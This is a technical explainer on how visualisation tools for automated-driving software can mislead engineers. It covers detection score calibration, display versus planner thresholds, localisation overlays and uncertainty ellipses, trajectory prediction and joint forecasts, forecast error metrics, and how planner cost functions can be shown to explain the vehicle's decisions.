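Beemelmanns and colleagues measured how far two detectors were from this standard. They grouped detections by score and compared the average score in each group with the share of boxes that matched a real object. If the boxes in one group have an average score of 0.9 and 70% of them match, the gap is 20 percentage points. They averaged the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more detections, and repeated the test on a version of the data with ten kinds of artificial corruption.

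| Average gap, in percentage points | Camera detector | Lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data, original scores | 8.6 | 15.5 |
| Normal data, after standard recalibration | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Corrupted data, original scores | 13.0 | 22.5 |
| Corrupted data, after standard recalibration | 7.4 | 7.1 |

The lidar detector was the more accurate of the two, but its original scores were further from true probabilities. Recalibration, which adjusts scores after training, helped a lot on normal data and less on corrupted data. The researchers' own method, which also accounts for how familiar an object looks, reduced the figures in the last row only slightly, to 7.2 and 6.9. Scores are therefore least reliable in conditions that the developers did not calibrate for, which is where an investigator may most want to rely on them. Calibration also applies only to objects that the detector found, so it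 can't help an investigator identify a pedestrian that the detector missed.

The viewer can also hide an object that the planner is responding to, if its display threshold is higher than the planner's threshold. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb has an existence score of 0.35, the planner considers every object above 0.3, and the viewer hides every object below 0.5. The vehicle slows for her while the screen shows an empty kerb. An engineer could easily report this as phantom braking (braking for something that isn't there), although the software responded to a weak but correct detection.

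The opposite mismatch is just as misleading. If the viewer shows every object with a confidence above 0.2 and the planner discards those below 0.5, a pedestrian who scores between the two appears on the screen, but the vehicle drives on as if nobody were there. The planner looks faulty, although the threshold had excluded her from its calculations.

A single confidence slider in the viewer may not match what the planner uses, since developers often set a different threshold for each class and the tracker also discards objects. *Beyond Benchmarks* added a tracker to another team's sign detector, and the tracker did not output 7.4% of the detections, mostly weak ones in tracks it had not yet confirmed. A safer design is to draw weak objects faintly, mark every object that reached the planner and print the thresholds on the image.

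### Laying live sensor data over the map

To check localisation, engineers lay the current lidar points over the stored map. If the estimated pose is right, the walls, kerbs and poles in the live scan coincide with those in the map. An error in position shifts the whole scan by the same amount. An error in heading rotates it around the vehicle, so nearby points still fit and distant ones do not:

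displacement ≈ distance × sin(heading error)

50 m × sin 1° ≈ 0.87 m

An engineer checking the heading should therefore look at the far end of the street.

The overlay also depends on which pose the viewer used. In Autoware's default setup, a scan matcher aligns the lidar points with the map, starting from the latest pose estimate, and a filter then combines the result with data from motion sensors. The planner receives the filter's pose. The scan matcher also publishes the aligned points, which can fit the map well even when the filter's pose is different. Engineers can compare the two poses with another Autoware plugin, which draws the recent history of poses from the filter, the scan matcher or satellite positioning.

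A scan can fit the map well even when the estimated position is wrong. In a long tunnel with smooth walls, for example, it fits almost as well at a position five metres further on. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) notes that a common matching method can be unreliable in places with few distinctive features. xmfcx (2021), who had used an older version of Autoware on several vehicles, wrote on a ROS help forum that the fitness score could look fine while the estimated position was drifting around the map. Autoware's current scan matcher also publishes the distance between its starting guess and its result, so engineers can see when that distance suddenly increases.

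### The uncertainty ellipse

Localisation software usually estimates its own uncertainty, and viewers draw this as an ellipse around the vehicle. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 metres along the road and 0.1 metres across it. For an ellipse that extends r standard deviations in each direction, the probability that the true position lies inside is:

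P = 1 − e^(−r²/2)

Setting P to 0.95 gives r² = −2 ln 0.05 ≈ 5.99, so r ≈ 2.448. The half-axes are 2.448 × 0.2 ≈ 0.49 metres along the road and 2.448 × 0.1 ≈ 0.24 metres across it. The more familiar factor of 1.96 applies to 95% in one dimension and is too small here.

| Standard deviations (r) | Chance that the true position is inside | Half-axes (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.20 and 0.10 |
| 1.96 | 85% | 0.39 and 0.20 |
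| 2.448 | 95% | 0.49 and 0.24 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 0.60 and 0.30 |

All four ellipses describe the same estimate, so readers can't interpret an ellipse without knowing its scale. Autoware's error monitor uses three standard deviations by default. It issues a warning when the ellipse's long radius reaches 1.2 metres and an error at 1.5 metres. The limits across the vehicle are much tighter, at 0.25 and 0.3 metres, because the lane leaves less room in that direction. The example estimate is right at the 0.3-metre error limit. Someone who compared the 95% ellipse with the same limits would read 0.24 metres and see no reason for a warning. Other Autoware scripts plot the monitor's status over a replayed drive, which shows when the uncertainty began to grow.

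The ellipse shows the software's estimate of its error, which may be wrong. One Autoware component assumes that the scan matcher reports a fixed uncertainty because the matcher cannot reliably calculate one that varies. An ellipse drawn from that fixed value is the same size in a featureless tunnel as on a street full of landmarks. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* trains a network to estimate the uncertainty of each scan. These estimates gave more accurate poses than fixed values on the drives tested.

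The *er.autopilot 1.0* team used its estimate of position uncertainty as a safety trigger. In one test, engineers turned off the correction signal for one of the car's two satellite receivers. The estimated standard deviation rose above 0.2 metres and the car braked, as intended. The test showed that the estimate responded to the lost signal, but the team could not check the estimate against the real error because they had no independent record of the car's position.

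An ellipse on the ground also doesn't show uncertainty in the vehicle's heading. Even when the ellipse is tiny, a heading error of about one degree shifts the estimated position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by almost a metre.

### When a localisation error looks like a perception error

A small error in the vehicle's estimated pose can put a correctly detected pedestrian in the vehicle's lane on the map, and the planner may slow the vehicle in response. In a top-down view, the error looks like a misplaced box.

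The camera image helps to distinguish detection errors from errors in the vehicle's estimated pose. Viewing software needs only the camera's calibration to project a pedestrian's box from the vehicle's coordinates into the image. If the log stores her position on the map instead, the software converts it back using the same wrong pose, and the error cancels out. Either way, a correctly detected box fits her in the image even when the wrong pose misplaces it on the map.

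| Cause | Her box on the camera image | Other objects on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misplaced her | Usually off, unless the error is in distance | In the right place |
| Wrong position of the vehicle | Fits | All shifted by the same amount |
| Wrong heading of the vehicle | Fits | All rotated, with larger shifts further away |

A calibration error can also displace many objects at once, but it usually shows in the camera image as well.

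Localisation errors can also produce false motion. If the vehicle's estimated position jumps by 0.3 metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, a parked car appears to have moved at 3 m/s. If the tracker works in map coordinates, every parked car on the street may then have a velocity arrow pointing the same way. This pattern suggests a localisation error, whereas a single false arrow suggests a fault in detection or tracking.

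A localisation error sometimes causes a real perception error. Some stacks use the map to work out where a traffic light should appear in the camera image, so if the pose is wrong, the software may analyse the wrong part of the image. The Autoware plugin takes each light's position from the map and its colour from the recognition result. The light would then appear in the right place on the screen but with the wrong colour, and an engineer would have to look at the image patch itself to see that it showed something else, such as sky.

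## Showing what the vehicle expected others to do

A box around a pedestrian shows only where she is now, even if it fits her perfectly. The planner also needs an estimate of where she may be by the time the ego vehicle reaches her. The prediction module produces this estimate, which no sensor can confirm at the time.

### Trajectories and future occupancy

A person's past movement may not reveal what she will do next. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains that prediction modules therefore output several plausible trajectories, and that a set covering too few possibilities may miss what she actually does.

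Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, describe a typical output, from a model developed largely at Waymo. The probability density of a complete future s is:

p(s) = Σₖ πₖ ∏ₜ N(sₜ; μₖₜ, Cₖₜ)

Here πₖ is the probability of trajectory k, μₖₜ is its position at time t, and Cₖₜ describes how far the real position may stray from that point under a normal distribution, N. A plain line on the screen shows only μ unless the viewing tool adds the probability and the spread.

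Other modules forecast occupancy grids instead of paths for individual road users. In *Occupancy Flow Fields for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2022), each cell holds the probability that part of a road user will cover it at a given future time. A second grid uses arrows to show where each cell's occupants came from. *OFMPNet* (2024) predicts eight such grids, one second apart, for a Waymo forecasting challenge.

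### What lines and heat maps leave out

Viewers usually draw trajectories as a fan of lines from each box. In Autoware's plugin, a line's colour identifies the road user, so a path with a probability of 10% looks as important as one with 60%. The demonstration video for *GoIRL* (2025), a forecasting method, varies the lines' transparency with probability. The most likely path is then easy to find, but an unlikely path into the road is hard to see, and that may be the path that matters most. The video also shows only vehicles within 50 metres that are moving faster than 2 m/s. This keeps the demonstration clear, but the same filter in an engineer's viewer would hide a pedestrian at the kerb and a car creeping out of a side street.

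A line showing a road user's predicted path has no width, so it can miss the ego vehicle's planned path even when the road user's body would overlap that path. In June 2026, Autoware's developers added an option to draw the ground area that a road user would cover along its predicted path. Lines also don't show timing, so two can cross even though one car would pass three seconds before the other. The same plugin can draw objects at their predicted positions a chosen number of steps ahead, which lets an engineer check whether they would be in the same place at the same time.

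A heat map works well for future occupancy, with stronger colours for higher probabilities. Like a grid of the present scene, it does not identify individual road users, so two patches of 50% could be one pedestrian who may go left or right, or two pedestrians who may each be somewhere else. Merging all eight grids into one picture makes a single moving car look like a long barrier. A time slider avoids this by showing one grid at a time, but if the grids are a second apart, a car moving at 15 m/s jumps 15 metres from one to the next.

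People can also misread a display that contains the right information. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested two ways of drawing hurricane forecasts, first with 182 students. Some saw a cone that widened as the storm's path became less certain, and others saw a set of possible tracks. The cone could lead people to think that the storm itself would grow. The tracks gave a better sense of the probabilities, but people judging the danger at one point could give too much weight to a single track that passed through it. The participants were novices looking at weather maps, so engineers may do better. Still, a widening band in front of a cyclist could be misread in the same way as the cone, and a single line across the vehicle's path may get more attention than its probability justifies.

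More lines also take more effort to read. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which drawing other road users' predicted paths increased passengers' cognitive load.

### A pedestrian with three possible futures

Suppose the prediction module gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 60% chance of waiting, a 30% chance of crossing and a 10% chance of turning back. A viewer that draws only the most likely path shows her standing still. If the vehicle slows because she may cross, the braking looks unnecessary.

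The path scored as most likely may also be wrong even when the correct one is among the predictions. A figure in *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) shows a bus that drove straight through a junction. The forecasting model gave all its predicted paths similar scores, with the correct one lowest. After the researchers added reasoning about traffic rules, the correct path scored highest. Displaying only the original top path would have hidden both the correct path and how close the scores were.

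Even a viewer that shows every recorded path will omit any that the prediction module discarded first. One of Autoware's prediction modules computes six trajectories per road user and, by default, does not publish any that score below 0.15. That threshold would remove the pedestrian's 10% chance of turning back, leaving 60% for waiting and 30% for crossing. A viewer that rescaled these to add up to 100% would show 67% and 33%, which the module never computed.

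The threshold can also remove every path in which she crosses. If the module splits that 30% equally among three walking speeds, each path gets 10%, which is below the 15% threshold. The planner and the recorder then receive only the path in which she waits. The display matches what the planner received, so an engineer would have to re-run the module with a lower threshold to find the missing paths.

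If every path falls below the threshold, the pedestrian still has a box but no line, which looks much like a forecast that she will stand still. By default, the module also publishes nothing for objects of class "unknown", so a forecast can disappear when an object's label briefly changes to "unknown".

### Two cars at a merge

Cars A and B are approaching a merge, and the module gives each of them a 50% chance of going and a 50% chance of yielding. These separate forecasts, which researchers call marginal forecasts, fit both columns of this table:

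| Outcome | If one driver always gives way | If the drivers act independently |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0% | 25% |
| Only A goes | 50% | 25% |
| Only B goes | 50% | 25% |
| Both yield | 0% | 25% |

In both columns, each car goes half the time, so a fan of lines drawn for each car looks the same. But the cars never conflict in one column, while in the other they both try to take the same gap a quarter of the time. Only a joint forecast, which assigns probabilities to whole scenes, distinguishes the two.

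A viewer can show a joint forecast one possible future at a time, with that future's probability beside it. *Multiple Futures Prediction* (2019) shows several futures in one drawing, using the same marker shape for all the vehicles in the same future and the vertical axis for time. Two paths in the same future then meet only if both cars reach the same spot at the same moment.

If the log contains only a separate forecast for each road user, a viewer cannot work out the joint forecast. Pairing one road user's most likely path with another's produces a scene that the software may have rated as impossible. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that such combinations can contradict the joint probabilities. A side-by-side figure in *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) shows trajectories from separate forecasts colliding,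 while those from a joint forecast of the same scene do not.

Drivers sometimes try to enter the same gap, so a joint forecast without collisions is not necessarily more accurate. Tolstaya and colleagues trained their model with a penalty for forecasts that put two vehicles in the same place. This penalty removes impossible scenes but might also lower the forecast probability of a real conflict.

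Joint forecasts take a lot of computation because the number of possible scenes grows quickly with each added road user. Ten road users with six possible paths each produce 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. The Waymo challenge that *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) uses for joint forecasts covers only two interacting road users at a time.

### Forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's plan

Now suppose the ego vehicle takes A's place at the merge. B has a 90% chance of yielding if the ego vehicle goes, but only a 10% chance if the ego vehicle yields. B's chance of yielding still averages 50% across the two plans, but it isn't 50% under either one. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a planner that accounts for this by forecasting the surrounding traffic separately for each possible ego trajectory.

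Tolstaya and colleagues measure the dependence by comparing the forecast for a particular plan with the forecast made without one:

influence = Σ p(outcome | plan) × ln [p(outcome | plan) / p(outcome)]

For B, when the ego vehicle goes, this is:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The result would be zero if the plan did not change the forecast. A viewer could use this number to highlight the few vehicles whose forecasts depend on the plan.

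The researchers tested their model on more than eight million pairs of vehicles. Giving the model one vehicle's future movement reduced its prediction error for the other by about 10%, averaged over six predicted paths weighted by their probabilities. The error of the best path fell by only 3%, which suggests that the extra information mainly helped the model choose among paths. The test used the first vehicle's actual movement, whereas on the road the model would receive a plan that the planner might revise a tenth of a second later.

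The clearest display puts two pictures of the same moment side by side. In one of Tolstaya and colleagues' examples, the forecast made without another vehicle's plan shows a car probably crossing a junction. When the forecast includes that vehicle's turn, the car yields. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) compares a car's behaviour with and without the ego vehicle in the scene. A single picture needs a separate colour for the plan. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) draws past movement in blue, the ego vehicle's plan in orange and the forecast based on that plan in white. The log also has to record which plan each forecast assumed, or an engineer may compare a forecast that assumed braking with a plan to accelerate.

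Such pictures can look convincing without being right. *PiP* (2020) showed 25 people pairs of videos, one of real traffic and one in which nearby cars followed forecasts for a different plan for the ego vehicle. When asked which video was unreasonable, viewers chose the simulated one 52.2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The forecasts looked natural, but nobody could check whether they were right, because the ego vehicle had never carried out those plans.

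The difference between two panels also doesn't prove that one vehicle influenced the other. Tolstaya and colleagues found a case where the model strongly linked two cars slowing in parallel lanes, although both were reacting to a traffic light.

### Comparing a forecast with what happened

An engineer checks an old forecast by freezing it on the screen, letting the recording continue and drawing the pedestrian's actual track over it. The engineer has to compare the forecast and actual positions at the same times. Suppose the pedestrian waits one second and then crosses at 1.4 m/s. The module had forecast that she would wait, cross immediately at that speed, or walk away from the road at the same speed.

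| Forecast | Probability | Error after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds (m) | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60% | 0, 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Cross | 30% | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Turn back | 10% | 1.4, 4.2, 7.0, 9.8 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

Without times, the line for crossing lies exactly on top of her real path, although she was always 1.4 metres behind the forecast.

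The last two columns show the standard measures. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and real positions, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last time step. When a module outputs several paths, researchers usually report the smallest value of each measure, called minADE and minFDE. Both are 1.4 metres here. Miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the paths ends within a set distance of the real position. With a limit of 2 metres, this case is not a miss, but it would have been if the module had output only its most likely path.

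Scoring only the best path gives credit for a choice that the vehicle could not have made at the time, and it rewards extra guesses. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that minADE kept improving as a model output more paths, whatever probabilities it gave them. Benchmarks therefore limit the number of paths, usually to six, according to *ModeSeq* (2024). Waymo's benchmark ranks models by mean average precision instead, which penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

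The usual error measures also don't detect conflicts between forecasts. Suppose a module outputs two scenes for cars A and B. One is perfect for A and 8 metres out for B, and the other is the reverse. The average error is zero if each car's best path is chosen separately, but 4 metres if both paths must come from the same scene. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) compared these two ways of scoring pedestrian forecasts with 20 possible futures in *Joint Metrics Matter*, and found that the whole-scene error was often twice the usual one.

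The recorded track may be faulty, especially if the tracker started a new one when the object's class changed. The vehicle's response can also affect the outcome. If the vehicle brakes for a pedestrian and she then crosses, her crossing is not a fair test of a forecast that assumed the vehicle would keep its speed.

### Why one bad outcome proves little

If the pedestrian crosses, the forecast that gave waiting a 60% chance may still have been right, because it also gave crossing a 30% chance. As with detection scores, engineers can check calibration only over many cases. Even if a perfect module made 100 independent forecasts that each gave crossing a 30% chance, the number of people who crossed would normally be between about 21 and 39. A log contains ten forecasts a second for the same pedestrian, but these are nearly the same case and shouldn't count as ten separate ones.

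A reliability diagram plots the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the module was overconfident. *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021) drew such diagrams for pedestrians and found overconfidence at every forecast length, with an average gap of 8.6 percentage points. A change to the training method reduced the average gap to 4.6 points.

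Good probabilities for individual paths don't guarantee a good estimate of collision risk. *CoSel* (2026) tested a predictor on 5,962 frames from 22 simulated routes. The path probabilities were off by about one percentage point on average, but the estimated risk of hitting someone was off by more than seven. With detections from the vehicle and from roadside sensors, the predictor overestimated medium risks:

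| Predicted risk | Observed frequency of contact |
|---|---|
| 35% | 24% |
| 65% | 46% |
| 75% | 57% |

The predictor also missed some dangers completely, and a risk map would have shown those places as safe. When it used only the vehicle's own detections, 7.1% of the test trajectories with a predicted risk of zero hit another road user. Adding the roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, so many of these errors probably involved road users that the vehicle had not detected.

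Calibration describes a group of forecasts, so it cannot identify which individual predictions to trust, as *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out. A module that gave every pedestrian a 30% chance of crossing would be perfectly calibrated if 30% of them crossed, but it would not show which ones were likely to. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that forecasting systems often underestimate uncertainty in new or complex scenes and overestimate it in familiar ones. These errors can partly cancel out in a single diagram, so auditors should ask for separate diagrams for different situations, such as children, night driving and junctions without signals.

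A repeated error in the same unusual situation is stronger evidence of a fault than a single error. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, explains that the software may wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. A display showing only boxes around detected objects might not have revealed this fault, because the pickup's box could have been in the right place while its predicted path was wrong.

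### Explaining why the software made a forecast

An engineer who finds a bad forecast will want to know what caused it. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) studied how surrounding road users affected the forecasts of five models. They removed road users in different combinations and calculated each one's average effect on the error, known as its Shapley value. A visualisation tool could colour each road user by this value, for example green for those that improved the forecast and red for those that worsened it.

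Many cars in an influence picture would be red, because including them makes the prediction worse. For one model, the best of its ten predicted paths had an average error of 1.05 metres with all surrounding road users included and 1.12 metres with none. With only the helpful ones, the error fell to 0.96 metres. Jost and colleagues also trained the same model five times, changing only the random starting conditions. The road users that helped differed between the five versions almost as much as if they had been picked at random, although each version's own results were fairly consistent. An influence picture therefore explains one trained version of the software, and engineers would have to redraw it after every retraining. The method also requires a record of what really happened, so it works on recordings but not in a live display.

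Some researchers build the explanation into the model. *Recall to Predict* (2026) describes a forecaster that picks movement patterns from a stored collection and then refines them into trajectories. Drawing the chosen patterns beside the final forecast shows whether a bad path started from an unsuitable pattern or went wrong during refinement, but not why the model picked that pattern.

Changing a model's internal values gives more direct evidence of what causes its forecasts. *Words in Motion* (2024) found recognisable features of motion in the internal values of forecasting networks. Altering those values changed the forecasts, so the features affected the output and were not just correlated with it.

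## Showing what the vehicle planned and why

A forecast that a pedestrian may cross affects the vehicle's motion only through the planner. It is fairly easy to draw the trajectory the planner chose, but showing why it chose that trajectory requires data about the alternatives, which a log of only the final trajectory doesn't contain.

### Route, manoeuvre, trajectory and command

*Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (Tong, Ajanovic and Stettinger, 2020) divides planning into four layers: the route, the path, the manoeuvre and the trajectory. An unexpected movement can start in any of these layers or in the control commands, so it helps to draw each separately.

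| Output | Example | Usual display |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Straight on for 800 metres, then right | Line along the lanes |
| Manoeuvre | Yield to the pedestrian | Icon or label on the road |
| Trajectory | Slow from 10 to 5 m/s over five seconds | Band on the road, with a plot of speed |
| Control command | Brake at 1 m/s² | Plot over time |

Suppose the vehicle unexpectedly moves left. If the route turns left at the next junction, the planner may be changing lanes early. If the route goes straight on, a manoeuvre label may show that the vehicle is passing a parked van. If the planned trajectory is straight as well, the engineer should check the steering commands.

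The most familiar display of a plan is a path overlay, which draws the trajectory on the road. In Apollo's Dreamview, a thick red line marks the route, a green band the planned trajectory and an orange zone an area to avoid. Like a plain forecast line, the band shows no timing, so plans to pass the pedestrian at 10 m/s and at 5 m/s can cover the same strip of road.

A speed profile supplies the missing information. One Autoware plugin plots speed, acceleration, curvature or sideways acceleration for several trajectories on one graph, against either time or distance. A ten-second wait at a crossing appears on a distance plot as a single point at zero speed, so the plot doesn't show how long the wait lasts.

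The fairest comparison of planned and executed motion uses the plan that the controller was following at each moment. If that plan called for 8.0 m/s and the vehicle was doing 8.6 m/s, the engineer can look for the cause in the controller, the limits on its commands, or the brakes. Other comparisons can mislead. If each new trajectory starts from the vehicle's current position, the latest plan always seems to fit, even when the vehicle follows its plans badly. Freezing one plan and drawing the later motion over it can make the vehicle seem to stray from its plan, when the planner may have replaced that plan a tenth of a second later for a good reason.

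### The distance-time graph

*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that ran on dozens of Apollo vehicles. It works out a path first and then a speed along that path. To plan the speed, it uses a graph with time on the horizontal axis and distance along the path on the vertical axis. Any object whose predicted movement overlaps the path appears on the graph as a blocked region. In one of the paper's examples, a car cuts in 40 metres ahead after two seconds, so a blocked region begins at two seconds and 40 metres. The speed plan is a line that has to avoid the blocked regions, and its slope is the vehicle's speed.

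Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the prediction module forecasts that a pedestrian will be in its lane between 3 and 5 seconds from now. With an allowance for the vehicle's length and a safety margin, the pedestrian blocks the path between 38 and 42 metres. The table gives the front bumper's position, in metres, under three plans.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
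| Blocked stretch | – | – | – | 38–42 | 38–42 | 38–42 |
| Keep speed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Slow at 1 m/s² | 0 | 9.5 | 18 | 25.5 | 32 | 37.5 |
| Brake at 1.5 m/s² to a stop | 0 | 9.3 | 17 | 23.3 | 28 | 31.3 |

If the vehicle kept its speed, its line would enter the block at about four seconds. The line for the slowing plan passes below the block, which means that the vehicle yields. To go first, the vehicle would need a line above the block, which would require it to cover 42 metres in three seconds. That takes an acceleration of about 2.7 m/s² and a final speed of 18 m/s. An engineer can see from the graph why going first was unattractive, which a top-down view of the street would not show.

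The same picture can also show traffic rules. Tong and colleagues describe research that treats speed limits and traffic lights as geometric obstacles. A red light, for example, becomes a block at the stop line that stays there until the light changes.

The graph also has weaknesses. A solid block may come from a forecast with a probability of only 30%. The blocks also depend on the path, so shifting the path slightly sideways can remove one. A pedestrian beside the path doesn't appear.

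The path and the speed plan can also influence each other. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the vehicle and an oncoming obstacle approach each other at 10 m/s and would meet 40 metres along the path. The planner shifts the path sideways at that point and slows the vehicle to 5 m/s for the pass. But at the lower speed they would meet at 30 metres, so the planner moves the shift there and recalculates the speed. Someone who compared the first path with the final speed plan would see the vehicle slow down ten metres before the sideways shift, for no apparent reason. The planner also uses its trajectory from the previous cycle to place moving obstacles, so the log must include that trajectory too.

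Some displays also mark active constraints, which are limits the plan has reached. If ordinary braking may not exceed 1 m/s², the slowing plan is at that limit throughout, whereas a speed limit of 13 m/s does not affect it. Fan and colleagues' planner checks more than 600 constraints in each calculation, too many to list on a screen. Showing only the active ones loses little information, because in the type of optimisation that produces this planner's final speed plan, removing an inactive one does not change the best plan.

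### How costs select a plan

Planners of this kind give each possible plan a cost and pick the cheapest. For a speed plan S(t), with S′, S″ and S‴ standing for speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), Fan and colleagues use:

C = w₁ ∫ g(S′ − V) dt + w₂ ∫ (S″)² dt + w₃ ∫ (S‴)² dt + w₄ C_obs

V is the reference speed for the road, and the function g can penalise driving too fast differently from driving too slowly. C_obs rises as the vehicle gets closer to obstacles. The weights w set how much each term counts.

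Squaring the acceleration penalises hard braking more heavily than gentle braking. Slowing by 5 m/s at 1 m/s² takes five seconds and adds 1² × 5 = 5 to the second integral. Slowing by the same amount at 2 m/s² takes half as long but adds 2² × 2.5 = 10.

Here is a simplified version for the pedestrian at the kerb, with the weights already applied:

| Option | Risk | Discomfort | Delay | Total cost |
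|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Stop | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The planner slows the vehicle. A moment later, the prediction module lowers its estimate of the chance that she will cross, which cuts both risk terms to 40% of their old values:

| Option | Risk | Discomfort | Delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
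| Stop | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Keeping speed now ranks best, although the planner's code and weights have not changed. An engineer who saw only the two trajectories could easily blame the planner.

An engineer can also calculate where the choice changes. If k multiplies both risk terms, keeping speed costs 5k, slowing costs k + 2 and stopping costs 7. Keeping speed and slowing cost the same when k = 0.5, and slowing and stopping cost the same when k = 5. So the vehicle keeps its speed if the risk falls below half its original value, stops if it rises above five times that value, and slows in between. A viewer could plot the three costs against k and mark the current value to show how close the planner was to a different decision.

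A vehicle can hesitate when two options have similar costs. If the forecast fluctuates around k = 0.5, the lowest-cost option alternates between keeping speed and slowing. Some planners therefore add a penalty for abandoning the current manoeuvre. In the second table, a penalty of 0.5 would raise the cost of keeping speed to 2.5 for a vehicle that was already slowing, so it would continue to slow at a cost of 2.4. A vehicle that met the same scene at a steady speed would not slow down. The cost display has to include this penalty, or the vehicle will appear to have picked the higher-cost option.

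Plotting the costs from only one step of the calculation can also mislead. Fan and colleagues' planner first searches a coarse grid to decide whether to yield or overtake, then smooths the result within the space that decision leaves. Only the coarse search has an obstacle term in its speed cost. In the smoothing step, obstacles limit where the vehicle may be, so a plot of the smoothing costs alone would show no cost for a pedestrian, even if she was the reason the vehicle slowed.

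Fan and colleagues concede that rules are easier to explain than cost functions. They still preferred a planner with fewer fixed rules because the older, rule-heavy one got stuck in unusual situations during Baidu's daily road tests.

### Chosen, rejected, and what would have changed the choice

A picture with one bold trajectory among several faint ones seems to explain a decision. It can blur three questions that need different data:

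| Question | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| What did the planner choose? | The selected trajectory |
| What did it reject? | Every candidate, with its cost terms or the rule that excluded it |
| What would have changed the choice? | The planner's full inputs, settings and software version, so that engineers can run it again |

The list of rejected candidates is often incomplete. If stopping is missing from the list, the planner may never have generated that option, a rule may have removed it before the cost comparison, or the recorder may not have stored it. Even a complete list covers only what the planner examined. Fan and colleagues note that their coarse search almost never finds the best plan because it looks only at points on a grid.

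Names can also mislead. Autoware's "path candidate" topic contains the path that a module is about to take, not a list of alternatives, and gives users a chance to interrupt the module. Autoware has a separate message type for candidate trajectories with scores, and the plugin for speed profiles can plot them.

**The largest cost may not explain the decision.** In the second cost table, the planner keeps the vehicle's speed, and the whole cost of that choice is risk. A viewer that labelled the decision with its largest cost term would show "risk" next to a vehicle that isn't slowing. But risk is the only term on which keeping speed is worse than slowing. The planner kept the speed because doing so avoids discomfort and delay.

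A large term can also be irrelevant. If a narrow street adds 10 to the cost of every option, that 10 doesn't change the ranking, even if it is the biggest number on the screen.

The reason for a choice therefore depends on the alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on psychologist Denis Hilton's idea that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". In the first cost table, the planner chose to slow the vehicle rather than keep its speed because the risk cost of slowing was 4 lower. It chose to slow the vehicle rather than stop it mainly because the delay cost of slowing was 3 lower.

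Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display on this principle for ships. Their planner adds up seven cost terms for each possible course and speed. The display compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as the lowest-cost plan that turns left. For each comparison, it finds the cost term that the proposal improves most and expresses it as something a sailor can use, such as the closest distance to another ship. Four experienced officers tried the display in simulated encounters. Their responses suggest that the comparisons helped them understand the planner's objectives, especially with several ships nearby, but that the extra information could add to their workload. The sample was very small, and the researchers chose the alternatives themselves. The added workload may matter less for an engineer replaying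 a log, who has more time than an officer on watch.

Showing only one cost as the reason for a decision also hides other costs that favoured the same option. Slowing rather than stopping lowers the delay cost by 3 and the discomfort cost by 2, but raises the risk cost by 1. Slowing would still have the lower total cost if either the delay or the discomfort were the same for both options. The display would show delay as the reason, although removing the difference in delay would not have changed the decision. A table of all the differences avoids this problem.

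*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) contrasts two statements about a car that stops for pedestrians: if they had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped, and if the car had not stopped, it would have run them over. A log of candidate plans can support the second statement, at least as a record of what the software expected. To test the first, engineers have to remove the pedestrians from the input and run the planner again.

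An object can be reason enough for a manoeuvre even if the vehicle would have done the same without it. If a red light and a pedestrian each require a stop, the vehicle would have stopped for the light alone, even though driving on would have hit the pedestrian.

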